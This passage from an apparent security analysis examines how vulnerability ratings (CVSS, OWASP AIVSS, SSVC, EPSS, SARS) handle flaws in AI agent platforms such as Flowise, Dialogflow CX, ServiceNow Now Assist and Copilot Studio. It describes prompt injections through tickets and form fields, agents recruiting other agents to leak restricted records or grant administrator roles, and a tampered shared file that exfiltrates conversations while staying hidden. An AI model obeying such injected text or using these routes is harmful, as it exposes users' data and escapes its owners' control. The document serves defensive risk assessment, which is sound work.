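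Zero Day Initiative reported the first flaw in Flowise's CSV Agent on 26 February 2026, and Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.0. On 23 April, the day GitHub published the record, Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw that became CVE-2026-70477 (*Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026). The researchers had tested version 3.1.1, so the attack worked despite the earlier fix.

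Attackers could get around the validator in at least two other ways. The CVE Program's *Flowise* (2026) record for CVE-2026-70470 covers code disguised with characters that look like ordinary letters. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69264* describes a flaw in which the attacker's code was in a part of the CSV Agent that the validator never checked. Action1's *CVE-2026-73484* lists at least 14 Critical flaws that Flowise fixed in version 3.1.3.

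GitHub was right to give the validator bypasses CVE identifiers. The CVE rules' exclusion for imperfect detectors doesn't cover fundamentally ineffective techniques, and a list of forbidden patterns is a poor defence when code that passes the check has full access to the server. Python has too many ways to write the same operation for such a list to be complete. If version 3.1.3 only improved the list, installing it would protect a server only against the known bypasses. A sandbox would have limited the damage from all three routes.

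## Shared agent platforms: how one flaw can reach many agents

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can do to a server, but it doesn't protect agents that share it from each other. In July 2026, the security company Varonis described this problem in Dialogflow CX, Google Cloud's platform for building customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Anyone allowed to edit one agent that used custom code could take over every other such agent in the same project. CVSS can record that harm spread beyond one agent, but not how many agents it reached.

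### One writable file in Dialogflow CX

Developers define a Dialogflow CX agent's behaviour in Playbooks, which can include Code Blocks written in Python. Google runs this code on its own servers. According to Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), all agents in the same Google Cloud project ran their Code Blocks in one shared environment. A file in that environment prepared and executed each Code Block, and any Code Block could overwrite the file.

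An attacker could therefore add a Code Block that replaced the file with a modified copy, which ran whenever any agent in the project executed a Code Block. The modified copy could read the whole conversation, send it to an outside server and make the agent post the attacker's words, such as a request to log in again. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, and the console would look normal while the modified file kept running. Customers could not see from Google's logs that the file had changed.

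Varonis also found that the environment had unrestricted internet access, so data could leave even if the customer had set up Google's perimeter controls to prevent that. The environment also gave out access tokens for a Google-managed account, but these were of limited use because the account had few privileges.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June. Neither company knows of any real attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw had no CVE identifier, and Varonis called it critical without publishing a CVSS score.

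A Google spokesperson said that "no customer action is required", according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Customers do not need to act to get the fix, but Varonis says that it and Google both recommend checking past Playbook updates for suspicious changes, such as edits by unusual users or at unusual times. Customers can also look for error messages that a malicious Code Block may have caused.

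### The entry point was a permission

This attack required the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission on at least one agent with Code Blocks and did not use prompt injection. The Hacker News pointed out that this requirement limits the realistic attackers to malicious insiders and people who have broken into a developer's account. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a member of the public could have started the attack by typing into a chatbot.

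The case still bears on prompt injection because it shows what an attacker could do after getting code to run in one agent. An injection into even the least important agent could expose the conversations of all the others if the platform runs model-written code, as Flowise did, in a shared environment as open as Google's was. A planted instruction might also make a developer's coding agent edit a Code Block, if that agent had the developer's cloud permissions. Both attacks are hypothetical for Dialogflow CX.

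The permission also allowed more than its name implies. A company might let someone update a Playbook to correct a chatbot's wording without realising this person could run Python alongside every other agent's code.

### A similar flaw that Google scored 9.4

Google did assign an identifier to another Dialogflow CX flaw fixed in the same period. NIST's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026) describes how a user with certain roles could import a crafted Playbook and potentially take over the whole Google Cloud project. Google patched the flaw in March 2026 and published the record in June, with the tag for hosted services and a note that customers didn't need to do anything.

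Both flaws were in Dialogflow CX, a hosted service, and both required the attacker to have an account, so neither fact can explain why Google treated them differently. The import flaw was potentially worse because it threatened everything in the project, whereas Varonis's attack affected only agents with Code Blocks. That difference could justify a lower score for the Varonis flaw, but it is a weak reason for not giving it an identifier.

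Google scored the import flaw 9.4 under CVSS 4.0 and rated all three kinds of harm to subsequent systems High. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) also lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, with Scope Unchanged. The two ratings conflict, because Scope Unchanged means the harm stays within the vulnerable service, while taking over a project through a chatbot service harms systems outside it.

The same question arises for the flaw that Varonis found. Low privileges fit an attacker who may edit one agent, and control of the shared file could plausibly cause a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under CVSS 3.1, the score then depends on Scope:

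```
Scope Unchanged
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
Base score     = 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, rounded up to 8.8

Scope Changed
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110
Base score     = 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.110) = 9.890, rounded up to 9.9
```

Changed seems the better Scope value. Customers could grant the edit permission for a single agent, so Google's access controls separated the agents, and the attack crossed that boundary. A scorer could still choose Unchanged on the grounds that the vulnerable component was the shared environment and the harm occurred inside it.

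### Instructions passed between ServiceNow agents

Agents can also affect each other because a platform lets them work together. ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can ask one another for help. In 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni showed that an injected instruction could spread from one agent to another this way.

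Costello used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He put instructions in a ticket's description and then, as an administrator, asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could not carry out the instructions itself, so it recruited a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave an attacker's account the administrator role and emailed data out.

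The attack worked because the agents had the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. Three defaults let the agents work together: the available language models supported this, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same channel in one team, and it made each published agent discoverable by the others.

ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks (The Hacker News, 2025). Costello partly agreed, saying the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". He could make a stronger argument from the CVE rules' provision on surprising, poorly documented defaults. AppOmni says administrators often don't realise their agents share a team, and ServiceNow's decision to clarify the documentation suggests it had been inadequate.

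ServiceNow also has a reasonable defence. According to AppOmni, such attacks succeed only if the agents' tools run without supervision, and customers can require approval for each action. Customers can also put agents that read untrusted text in a different team from agents that change records. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, but neither measure requires it.

If ServiceNow had scored the behaviour as a flaw, the CVSS 3.1 score would have been 7.3 with Scope Unchanged or 8.7 with Scope Changed. Both scores are based on an attacker with a basic account, a user who triggers the agent, and a high loss of confidentiality and integrity. The number of other agents the first agent could recruit would not change either score.

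### CVE-2025-12420: acting as another user

ServiceNow did assign an identifier to a flaw that Costello reported on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow's agent software let outside programs send messages to a customer's agents if they presented a secret, but every customer had been shipped the same secret. When a program also gave a user's email address, ServiceNow treated its messages as that user's without asking for a password or a second form of authentication. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore instruct agents as that administrator.

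In the demonstration AppOmni published, Costello got an agent to create an account and give the account administrator rights. The agent asked the attacker for confirmation before each step, and the attacker only had to send another message agreeing.

Like the Dialogflow CX flaw, this one did not require prompt injection. The agent followed instructions that the platform had wrongly attributed to an authorised user. Costello judged that impersonation alone carried relatively little risk, mainly that an attacker could send support staff a misleading message without seeing the reply. But an attacker could use the same access to direct a powerful agent, which ServiceNow supplied to all customers, and take control of a customer's whole ServiceNow system.

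According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow fixed most hosted systems on 30 October, a week after the report, by replacing the secret and removing the powerful agent. Customers who ran the software themselves and some hosted customers with unusual configurations had to install an update, so the record published in January 2026 was useful to them.

NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* shows ServiceNow's CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3, with every impact rated High for both the vulnerable system and subsequent systems. A threat metric, which records that only proof-of-concept exploit code existed, lowers the score from a base of 10.0 to 9.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists 9.3 as the base score, so a reader comparing it with other base scores would underrate the flaw.

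Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) reproduces the NVD's assessment, which scores the flaw 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 with Scope Unchanged. The NVD therefore disagrees with ServiceNow about whether the flaw harmed other systems. Setting Scope to Changed would raise the NVD's score only to 10.0, because a flaw that gives an outsider full control of one system already scores close to the maximum.

### What the scores record about each kind of sharing

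These cases involve three kinds of sharing, which CVSS treats differently: a runtime that executes several agents' code, credentials or connectors that several agents use, and a vendor's service that many customers use.

Under FIRST's specification for CVSS 3.1, a component that works solely for another belongs to the same security scope, even if each has its own access controls. Harm to a runtime that serves only one agent would therefore leave Scope Unchanged. If the runtime serves several agents with separate permissions, harm to agents other than the one attacked is a good reason to choose Changed.

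But CVSS 3.1 then rates only the component that suffers the worst outcome. Twenty agents that each lose all their conversations get the same rating as one agent that does. CVSS 4.0 has separate ratings for subsequent systems, but one set of three ratings covers all of those systems. Value Density, the supplemental metric for how much an attacker gains from one exploit, would be Concentrated for a busy shared runtime, but that wouldn't change the score.

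**Shared credentials.** Agents that use the same account or connector can be exposed together even if their code runs separately. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 studied this problem in Vertex AI, another Google platform for agents. They compromised one service account with broad default permissions and gained privileged access to data in a customer's project. They also reached restricted software images and source code in a Google-owned project.

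Under CVSS 3.1, Scope would be Changed if the credentials open a system with its own access controls, unless that system serves only the vulnerable agent. CVSS 4.0 would record the harm under subsequent systems. The Value Density rating is less obvious, because Sysdig defines the metric by the resources an attacker controls after a single exploit, but its definition of Diffuse refers to the resources of the system that contains the flaw. A small agent with powerful credentials could therefore be rated Diffuse or Concentrated. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* favours Concentrated, because its test is whether compromising one machine gives access to multiple assets.

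Neither version records how many agents use the credentials. That number also matters after an attack, because an owner replacing a leaked key must update every agent that uses it without interrupting the agents' work.

When customers share a vendor's service, one attack may cross from one customer's data to another's, which would support a Scope of Changed or High impact ratings for subsequent systems. In other cases, such as ServiceNow's, an attacker has to repeat the attack for each customer. CVSS's exploitability metrics still capture some of the effect of ServiceNow's shared secret. If each customer had had a different secret, an attacker would have needed to obtain each one, which would have made attack complexity High and reduced the NVD's score from 9.8 to 8.1.

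ServiceNow also filled in the supplemental metrics, rating the flaw as automatable and its Value Density as Concentrated. These ratings suggest that an attacker could exploit the flaw at many companies and gain a lot at each. They don't measure how many companies were exposed, and FIRST's specification for CVSS 4.0 explicitly leaves out the number of customers affected, as version 3.1 did. AppOmni reported that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications, but a security vendor's customers are not a representative sample.

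### The same flaw in an isolated agent and a shared one

Suppose two agents have the same prompt-injection flaw. Each reads entries from a public form and can send email to any address. One agent can read only one customer list, which nothing else uses. The other uses the same credentials as twenty more agents, some of which update customer records. An attacker who injects instructions into the second agent can therefore read and change whatever those credentials allow.

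The table assumes that both agents' tools accept any request the credentials permit. Like Microsoft's vector for ShareLeak, it does not count sending the email as a loss of integrity.

| Metric or fact | Agent with one read-only list | Agent sharing credentials with twenty others |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, complexity, privileges, user interaction | Network, Low, None, None | The same |
| Scope (3.1) | Unchanged | Changed |
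| Confidentiality (3.1) | High | High |
| Integrity (3.1) | None | High |
| **CVSS 3.1 base score** | **7.5** | **10.0** |
| Harm to vulnerable system (4.0) | High confidentiality loss only | The same |
| Harm to subsequent systems (4.0) | None | High confidentiality and integrity loss |
| **CVSS 4.0 base score** | **8.7** | **9.3** |
| Value Density (4.0) | Diffuse | Concentrated |
| Number of other agents sharing the credentials | 0, not recorded | 20, not recorded |

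The score rises because the credentials give access to other systems and permit changes. If the credentials were read-only, the second agent would score 8.6 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 under CVSS 4.0. Sharing the credentials with more agents would not change the vector or the score, as long as the credentials gave access to the same kinds of systems.

CVSS 3.1 rates Confidentiality as High for both agents, although one attack exposes a single list and the other exposes the records behind 21 agents. The CVSS 4.0 score rises by only 0.6, but its vector shows more clearly that the harm to the agent itself is the same and the additional harm is elsewhere.

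If both agents ran on the same platform, the vendor would normally publish only one base score for the flaw. That score would be 10.0 if the vendor scored the agent with shared credentials and 7.5 if it scored the isolated agent, so one owner would see a score that didn't fit their agent. FIRST's user guide for CVSS 3.1 allows separate base scores for different product versions, platforms and operating systems. A vendor could similarly publish separate scores for isolated and shared configurations.

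### Whether customers can assess reach themselves

FIRST already tells customers to adjust CVSS base scores for their own systems, which is a good reply to the complaint that the scores ignore reach. The owner of the isolated agent could change Scope back to Unchanged, and the owner of 21 connected agents could investigate all of them regardless of the published score.

This works if customers know how their agents are connected. The CVSS 4.0 specification implies that they do, since it describes threat and environmental information as "available to only the end consumer". But Varonis found that Google's customers could neither see nor control the environment that ran their Code Blocks. A customer who had given every agent its own narrow permissions could have wrongly concluded that the agents were isolated.

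To judge how far an attack could spread, a customer would need to know:

- which agents share a runtime, and whether code from one can alter files that another uses
- which accounts and connectors each agent uses, and everything those accounts can read or change
- which agents can call each other, and whose permissions apply when they do
- whether the vendor uses the same secrets or keys for several customers
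- which of these actions appear in logs, and when the flawed version was running

Customers can check some of this in their own settings. ServiceNow administrators can see which teams their agents belong to, and any company can list the permissions it has granted. Only the vendor can say whether customers share runtimes or secrets, and it could document this before anyone finds a flaw.

CVSS's environmental metrics have no field for the number of agents, so a customer has to record that number alongside the score and use it to decide how many agents to investigate, how many credentials to replace and which people to notify.

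## Other ways to rate agent flaws, tested on the same cases

Several groups have proposed ratings that consider more about an agent than CVSS does. Some adjust the CVSS score for the agent's abilities. Others recommend an action instead of a score, or estimate how likely an attack is. ShareLeak and SearchLeak are good test cases because their mechanisms are public and their CVSS scores are disputed.

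### AIVSS: ten questions about the agent

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the premise that an agent's abilities make ordinary flaws more severe. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection in a passive reporting tool is dangerous, but the same flaw is catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

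The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and rates ten properties of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. The total determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the formula fills:

```
Factor sum = total of the ten ratings (0 to 10)
AARS       = (10 − CVSS score) × (Factor sum ÷ 10) × ThM
AIVSS      = (CVSS score + AARS) × Mitigation factor,
             rounded to the nearest tenth
```

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the uplift. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if exploit code or a detailed walkthrough is public, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are written in plain language and need no programming, and because other agents can turn a published description into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for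 strong ones validated under real conditions.

### ShareLeak under AIVSS

Microsoft scored ShareLeak only under CVSS 3.1, and OWASP doesn't allow 3.1 scores as input. Converting Microsoft's metric values to version 4.0, with a high loss of confidentiality in the vulnerable system and no other harm, gives a score of 8.7. The ratings below describe the agent in Capsule's demonstration. Any property that the published accounts don't mention is rated as absent.

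| Factor | What a rating of 1.0 requires | ShareLeak | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without human approval | 1.0 | A form entry started the agent and nobody approved the email |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 | It could read SharePoint lists and send email, but not administer systems |
| Language | Natural language drives the use of tools | 1.0 | Text in a comments field redirected it |
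| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5 | It acted on the form entry and the lists |
| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guards | 1.0 | A safety mechanism flagged the request, but the email still went out |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | Logs can show its actions, but not fully explain the model's choice |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | 0.0 | No memory reported |
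| Identity | Can change roles or cross customer boundaries | 0.0 | Fixed permissions assumed |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0 | One agent |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.0 | None reported |
| **Factor sum** | | **4.5** | |

Capsule has demonstrated the attack, so ThM is 0.97. The defences in place at the time failed, so the mitigation factor is 1.00.

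```
AARS  = (10 − 8.7) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 0.567
AIVSS = (8.7 + 0.567) × 1.00     = 9.267, rounded to 9.3
```

AIVSS therefore rates ShareLeak as Critical, while Microsoft's score rates it High. Switching from CVSS 3.1 to 4.0 accounts for 1.2 points of the 1.8-point difference, so most of the increase has nothing to do with agents.

Other assessors would choose some ratings differently, but the score here would change little. Raising tools, context and opacity to 1.0 gives 9.5. Lowering context and opacity to zero and non-determinism to 0.5 gives 9.1. A factor sum of 2.0 is enough to make the flaw Critical, and autonomy and language alone add up to that in any agent that acts unattended on what it reads.

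The CVSS input matters at least as much. If the scorer also counts SharePoint as a subsequent system that lost confidential data, the CVSS 4.0 score is 9.2 and the AIVSS score is 9.5. Entering Microsoft's 7.5, against OWASP's instruction, gives an AIVSS score of 8.6, which is only High. Scorers still have to settle where Copilot Studio ends and SharePoint begins before they can calculate an AIVSS score.

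### When AIVSS falls below the CVSS score

At the default mitigation factor of 1.00, the CVSS score is the "baseline risk floor" that OWASP describes, because the uplift can't be negative. Once the assessor gives credit for defences, the OWASP score can fall below it. ShareLeak scores 7.7 with partial mitigation and 6.2 with strong mitigation, both below its CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7. The 6.2 is also below Microsoft's score of 7.5.

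The sum inside the brackets can't exceed 10, so the highest possible AIVSS score is 8.3 with partial mitigation and 6.7 with strong mitigation. A flaw in an agent with strong mitigation therefore can't be rated High, even if its CVSS score is 10.0.

Good defences can reasonably lower a rating, but the rating then depends on who assesses them. OWASP requires evidence that strong defences work reliably and, where applicable, that they block the action when they fail. The vendor of a hosted platform can test this, but a customer usually can't. The vendor could therefore publish a score of 6.2 and the customer 9.3 for the same agent, even if both followed the same instructions.

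The 0.67 limit also suits some defences badly. OWASP set it because no mitigation can remove all the residual risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. That reasoning applies well to a classifier that looks for suspicious text, but poorly to a fixed rule that stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, which blocks ShareLeak's route whatever the model does. Under CVSS 3.1, such a rule can reduce the owner's score to 0.0. Entering that zero into the AIVSS formula, with the other ratings unchanged, still gives 4.4.

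AIVSS 0.5, an earlier version, could also produce scores below CVSS, but for a different reason. It averages the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses this version and defends averaging because it keeps the result between 0 and 10 and gives both parts equal weight. But in one calculation, a CVSS score of 8.9 becomes 6.3 because the agent's factor sum is lower than the CVSS score.

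That result implies a factor sum of 4.0. The same numbers give 9.3 under the version 0.8 formula. ShareLeak would have scored 6.4 under version 0.5 if its ten ratings had stayed the same. *Beyond the Mandate* appeared in August 2026, five months after version 0.8, so both scales are in use. An AIVSS score therefore means little without its version number.

### How well AIVSS separates serious flaws from minor ones

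OWASP applies version 0.8 to ten invented scenarios. The scenarios' CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High.

The median factor sum in OWASP's examples is 7.5. With that sum and the default multipliers, the formula gives any flaw with a CVSS score above zero at least 7.3, and a CVSS score of 6.2 is enough for Critical. A one-point difference between two CVSS scores shrinks to 0.27 points. A security team that already has too many High and Critical findings would get more.

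OWASP says AIVSS can "significantly reshuffle" the order of findings, and tells teams to follow the new order. The order can change between flaws in agents with different abilities. But if two flaws are in the same agent and get the same factor ratings and multipliers, the one with the higher CVSS score can never rank below the other. The scoring instructions do allow different factor ratings for the same agent. The scale is based on whether the agent possesses a property, but several worked examples give zero because the property wasn't "relevant to this scenario". Assessors who read this differently will get different totals for one agent.

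In the most striking example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, and the score rises from 2.1 under CVSS 4.0 to 7.1 under AIVSS. The CVSS score is doubtful. OWASP rated user interaction as Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but that metric concerns people other than the attacker. With user interaction set to None, the CVSS score would be 6.3 and the AIVSS score 8.6. The increase would be 2.3 points instead of 5.0, so more than half of the original increase came from the low starting score.

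OWASP's method also counts an agent's connections twice. OWASP tells assessors to base the CVSS 4.0 ratings for subsequent systems on everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then raise the score for the same connections.

The factor ratings may be more useful than the score because they show an owner which properties of an agent make a flaw worse. OWASP recommends restricting those properties when the uplift is large. In ShareLeak's case, however, requiring a person to approve every action would lower the autonomy rating from 1.0 to 0.0 but the score only from 9.3 to 9.1, unless the assessor also changed the CVSS input or the mitigation factor.

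OWASP acknowledges some of these limitations. It warns against averaging AIVSS scores or treating differences within a band as meaningful, and it says the 0.67 limit is provisional and based on "framework design consensus". The CVSS 3.1 equation, by contrast, was fitted to expert judgements of real flaws. OWASP plans to calibrate the mitigation factor once organisations report how well their defences work.

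Scoring formulas are useful only for flaws that someone has catalogued. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drafted a manual for a CNA devoted to agents, with its own scope test and extra metrics. Vendors that are CNAs would normally still decide first whether to assign a CVE identifier, so a specialised CNA would be most useful for small open-source agents and for cases like PipeLeak.

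### SSVC: an action instead of a number

SSVC is the decision tree behind the ratings that CISA adds to CVE records. In CISA's version, the user answers four questions and follows the branches to one of four outcomes, without any arithmetic.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: is anyone exploiting the flaw? | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Automatable: can an attacker automate the steps? | No, yes |
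| Technical impact: how much control or information does the attacker gain? | Partial, total |
| Mission and well-being: how much does the organisation or the public depend on the affected system? | Low, medium, high |

Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track\* adds closer monitoring. Attend means a faster fix with managers' attention, and Act means a fix as soon as possible with senior leaders involved. CISA publishes the first three answers, and the organisation supplies the fourth.

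A hospital that uses a Copilot Studio agent to sort urgent patient enquiries and relies on Microsoft 365 Copilot for administration would answer "high" to the last question. An events company that uses both products for minor conveniences would answer "low". In the CVE Program's record for ShareLeak, CISA rated the flaw as automatable, with total impact. In Microsoft's record for SearchLeak, CISA rated the flaw as not automatable, with partial impact. CISA found no exploitation of either flaw.

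| Flaw and exploitation answer | Hospital | Events company |
|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak, no exploitation (CISA's answer) | Attend | Track |
| ShareLeak, public proof of concept | Attend | Track |
| ShareLeak, active exploitation | Act | Attend |
| SearchLeak, no exploitation (CISA's answer) | Track | Track |
| SearchLeak, public proof of concept | Track\* | Track |
| SearchLeak, active exploitation | Attend | Track |

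The tree's advice for the hospital differs between the two flaws mainly because CISA judged that attackers could automate ShareLeak but not SearchLeak. Its advice on ShareLeak also differs between the two organisations, whereas a single published score would be the same for both.

The proof-of-concept rows are probably the right ones to use now, because CISA gave its answers for both flaws before the techniques became public. For the hospital, switching to those rows moves SearchLeak up one level and leaves ShareLeak unchanged.

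SSVC still depends on judgement, and CISA's judgements about Copilot leaks are hard to reconcile. In Microsoft's record for CVE-2026-24299, CISA rated the technical impact as total, although the flaw has a CVSS score of only 5.3. It rated CVE-2026-42827 as automatable with partial impact, but rated SearchLeak, which was published with the same one-sentence description, as not automatable. For the hospital, with no known exploitation, the outcome would be Track\* for CVE-2026-24299, Attend for CVE-2026-42827 and Track for SearchLeak. CISA doesn't explain these differences in the records. A disputed answer about technical impact can therefore change an SSVC outcome, just as one about Scope changes a CVSS score.

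Trackers can also undo the main advantage of SSVC by answering its questions on each organisation's behalf. vuln.today lists an SSVC outcome of "Scheduled" for SearchLeak, using the version of the tree for organisations that run the software. The inputs to that version include how exposed the system is and how much harm people would suffer. vuln.today entered "open" and "high" for everyone, so the hospital and the events company would see the same outcome.

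SSVC is also harder to apply to hosted services, because its outcomes are about how soon to fix a flaw, and Microsoft had fixed both of these flaws before customers heard of them. The hospital would have to translate Attend into other work, such as searching the agent's outgoing email first or restricting where it can send messages. The tree would have been more useful to Microsoft between the report and the fix. OWASP's AIVSS team is drafting an SSVC approach for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS scores, and it could define outcomes for this kind of work.

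### EPSS and the list of exploited flaws

EPSS, the 30-day forecast of exploitation, comes from a statistical model trained on exploitation that security companies have detected and on features of each CVE, such as its type, age and any published exploit code.

In June 2026, Exploit Intel listed an EPSS score of 0.50 per cent for Microsoft's SearchLeak flaw, and vuln.today listed 0.08 per cent. Both are far too low to affect anyone's priorities. Neither should reassure customers about what happened before the fix, because EPSS estimates only future exploitation.

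CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. SearchLeak isn't listed, according to vuln.today. ForcedLeak and PipeLeak have no CVE identifiers, so they couldn't be listed no matter how many attackers had used them, and EPSS has no estimate for them.

Even with an identifier, a flaw in a hosted service leaves little evidence for either system. When attackers scan the internet for vulnerable Flowise servers, many organisations can see the traffic, and security companies can record it with decoy servers. Nobody outside Microsoft can run a decoy copy of Copilot Studio. In an attack like ShareLeak, a form entry arrives and the agent sends an email, both through Microsoft's servers, so only Microsoft and the customer could notice. The customer would then have to connect the email to a particular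 CVE and report it.

Public exploit code is also a misleading factor when rating flaws in hosted services. Vuln.today gives SearchLeak a priority score of 58, including 20 points because somebody posted exploit code. On installed software, such code threatens everyone who hasn't updated. But Microsoft had fully mitigated SearchLeak when it published the record, so no unpatched copy remained. The posted code could still help a customer recognise an old attack in its logs.

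These gaps also affect the public records. If outsiders can't easily see that a flaw in a hosted agent has been exploited, NIST is less likely to give its CVE record attention as a known exploited flaw, and the vendor's score is more likely to go unchecked.

### Fifty-six attacks and four rating methods

Two studies are often relevant to claims that existing ratings fail for AI. In both, language models chose the ratings.

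Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, two kinds of jailbreak, and attacks that poison training data or copy a model. They rated every attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and the OWASP method combines estimates of likelihood and impact.

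GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI rated the attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the models' answers for each factor, rounded the averages and reviewed the models' reasoning. They then measured how much the ratings varied across attacks, using the coefficient of variation for numerical factors and entropy (a measure of diversity) for categorical ones.

The ratings varied very little. Broadly worded factors distinguished the attacks better than factors with fixed technical values, such as the CVSS metrics. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that rigid methods suit these attacks poorly and called for more general metrics designed for language models.

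Low variation in the scores makes attacks hard to rank, but it has several possible causes. The methods may miss important differences. The attacks may also be similar in what CVSS measures, since most of them send text to a model over a network. Averaging three raters' scores and rounding the result also tends to remove variation. The study had no independent measure of harm, so it can't show which attacks should have scored higher.

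Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the models against published ratings for nine older, conventional CVEs. The models' CVSS vectors matched the published ones in seven cases, though the models may have seen those vectors in training. Their SSVC answers matched in only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That explanation fits two of the eight SSVC mismatches. In three others, the models downgraded the technical impact from total to partial, which the passage of time wouldn't explain. The study's SSVC results therefore deserve less weight than its CVSS results.

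The choice of attacks also matters, because an attack on a model has no fixed impact until somebody connects the model to data and tools. In the ShareLeak table, the same injection scored anywhere from 0.0 to 9.3 depending on the Copilot Studio agent. Rating attacks without a deployed product leaves out most of that variation.

DREAD includes two factors that matter for agents and that CVSS leaves out. The affected-users score would distinguish a flaw in one agent from a flaw in thousands, and the reproducibility score would reflect how often an injection works. Outsiders rarely have the facts needed to score either.

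### SkillVetBench and the average of 3.57

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are add-ons of instructions and tools that people install in their agents. A malicious skill can hide harmful behaviour in ordinary sentences, where a scanner that looks only at code won't find it. SkillVetBench has a language model read each skill, choose the CVSS 4.0 metrics and explain them. The standard CVSS calculation then produces the score.

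Skills in the prompt-injection category had an average CVSS score of 3.57, in the Low band. Those that exposed data averaged 1.84. Hossain and colleagues see these low scores as a limit of CVSS, which has no metric for how easily text can hijack an agent or how much more dangerous a skill becomes when combined with others.

The figure seems inconsistent with the published records, in which Microsoft, Amazon and GitHub scored EchoLeak, ShareLeak, the Kiro Web flaw and the Cursor flaw between 7.5 and 9.3 under CVSS 3.1. A prompt injection can score high under CVSS if the scorer recognises that data will leak or commands will run. The model in SkillVetBench read the skills without running them, so it had to infer the consequences.

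A malicious skill is also closer to malware than to a flaw. CVSS measures what an attacker can do by exploiting a vulnerable component, but when someone installs a harmful add-on, it isn't obvious which component is vulnerable. This may partly explain the low average.

Elsewhere in the project, the share of malicious skills detected ranged from 35 to 95 per cent depending on which of four models was used. AI raters can also err in either direction. The models that Feng and colleagues tested rated many bug reports too high. Vuln.today's AI gave SearchLeak another CVSS 3.1 score, 6.8, by assuming High complexity, a Changed Scope and no click.

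Hossain and colleagues propose their own measure, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), which uses five ratings from 0 to 3:

```
SARS = (2 × instruction risk + 1.5 × data sensitivity
        + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × blast radius
        + 2 × chain amplification) ÷ 2.7
```

Instruction risk is how freely outside text can change what the skill does. Blast radius is how far the harm spreads, and chain amplification is how much worse the harm gets when skills work together. The scale was designed for skills, but it can also be applied to the ShareLeak agent. The form text went straight into the instructions (rated 3), the agent held personal data (2), a sent email can't be taken back (3), and the agent could read data and then send it out (2). The score is 7.2 if the blast radius is one company's customer list (1), or 8.7 if the customers count as outside parties (3).

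Both scores are High, the same band Microsoft had already chosen. Unlike CVSS, SARS records that the harm can't be undone and that reading and sending are more dangerous together. But its blast-radius rating has only four levels, so twenty agents and two hundred on the same platform would get the same rating.

The weights are a design choice. When Hossain and colleagues weighted the five ratings equally, the score for the average memory-poisoning skill fell only from 6.65 to 6.59. The exact weights therefore matter less when the five ratings rise and fall together. Showing that the score predicts harm would still require data on what the skills did to people who installed them.

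### Whether the published scores are too low

Most of these proposals are based on the belief that CVSS understates the danger of agents, but there is a reasonable case that it doesn't. As of August 2026, few confirmed attacks of this kind were public, and CISA had recorded no exploitation of any of the four Microsoft flaws above.

CVSS may even rate these flaws too high, because a base score assumes repeatable success. The Kiro Web attack worked only with certain models, and EchoLeak depended on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email.

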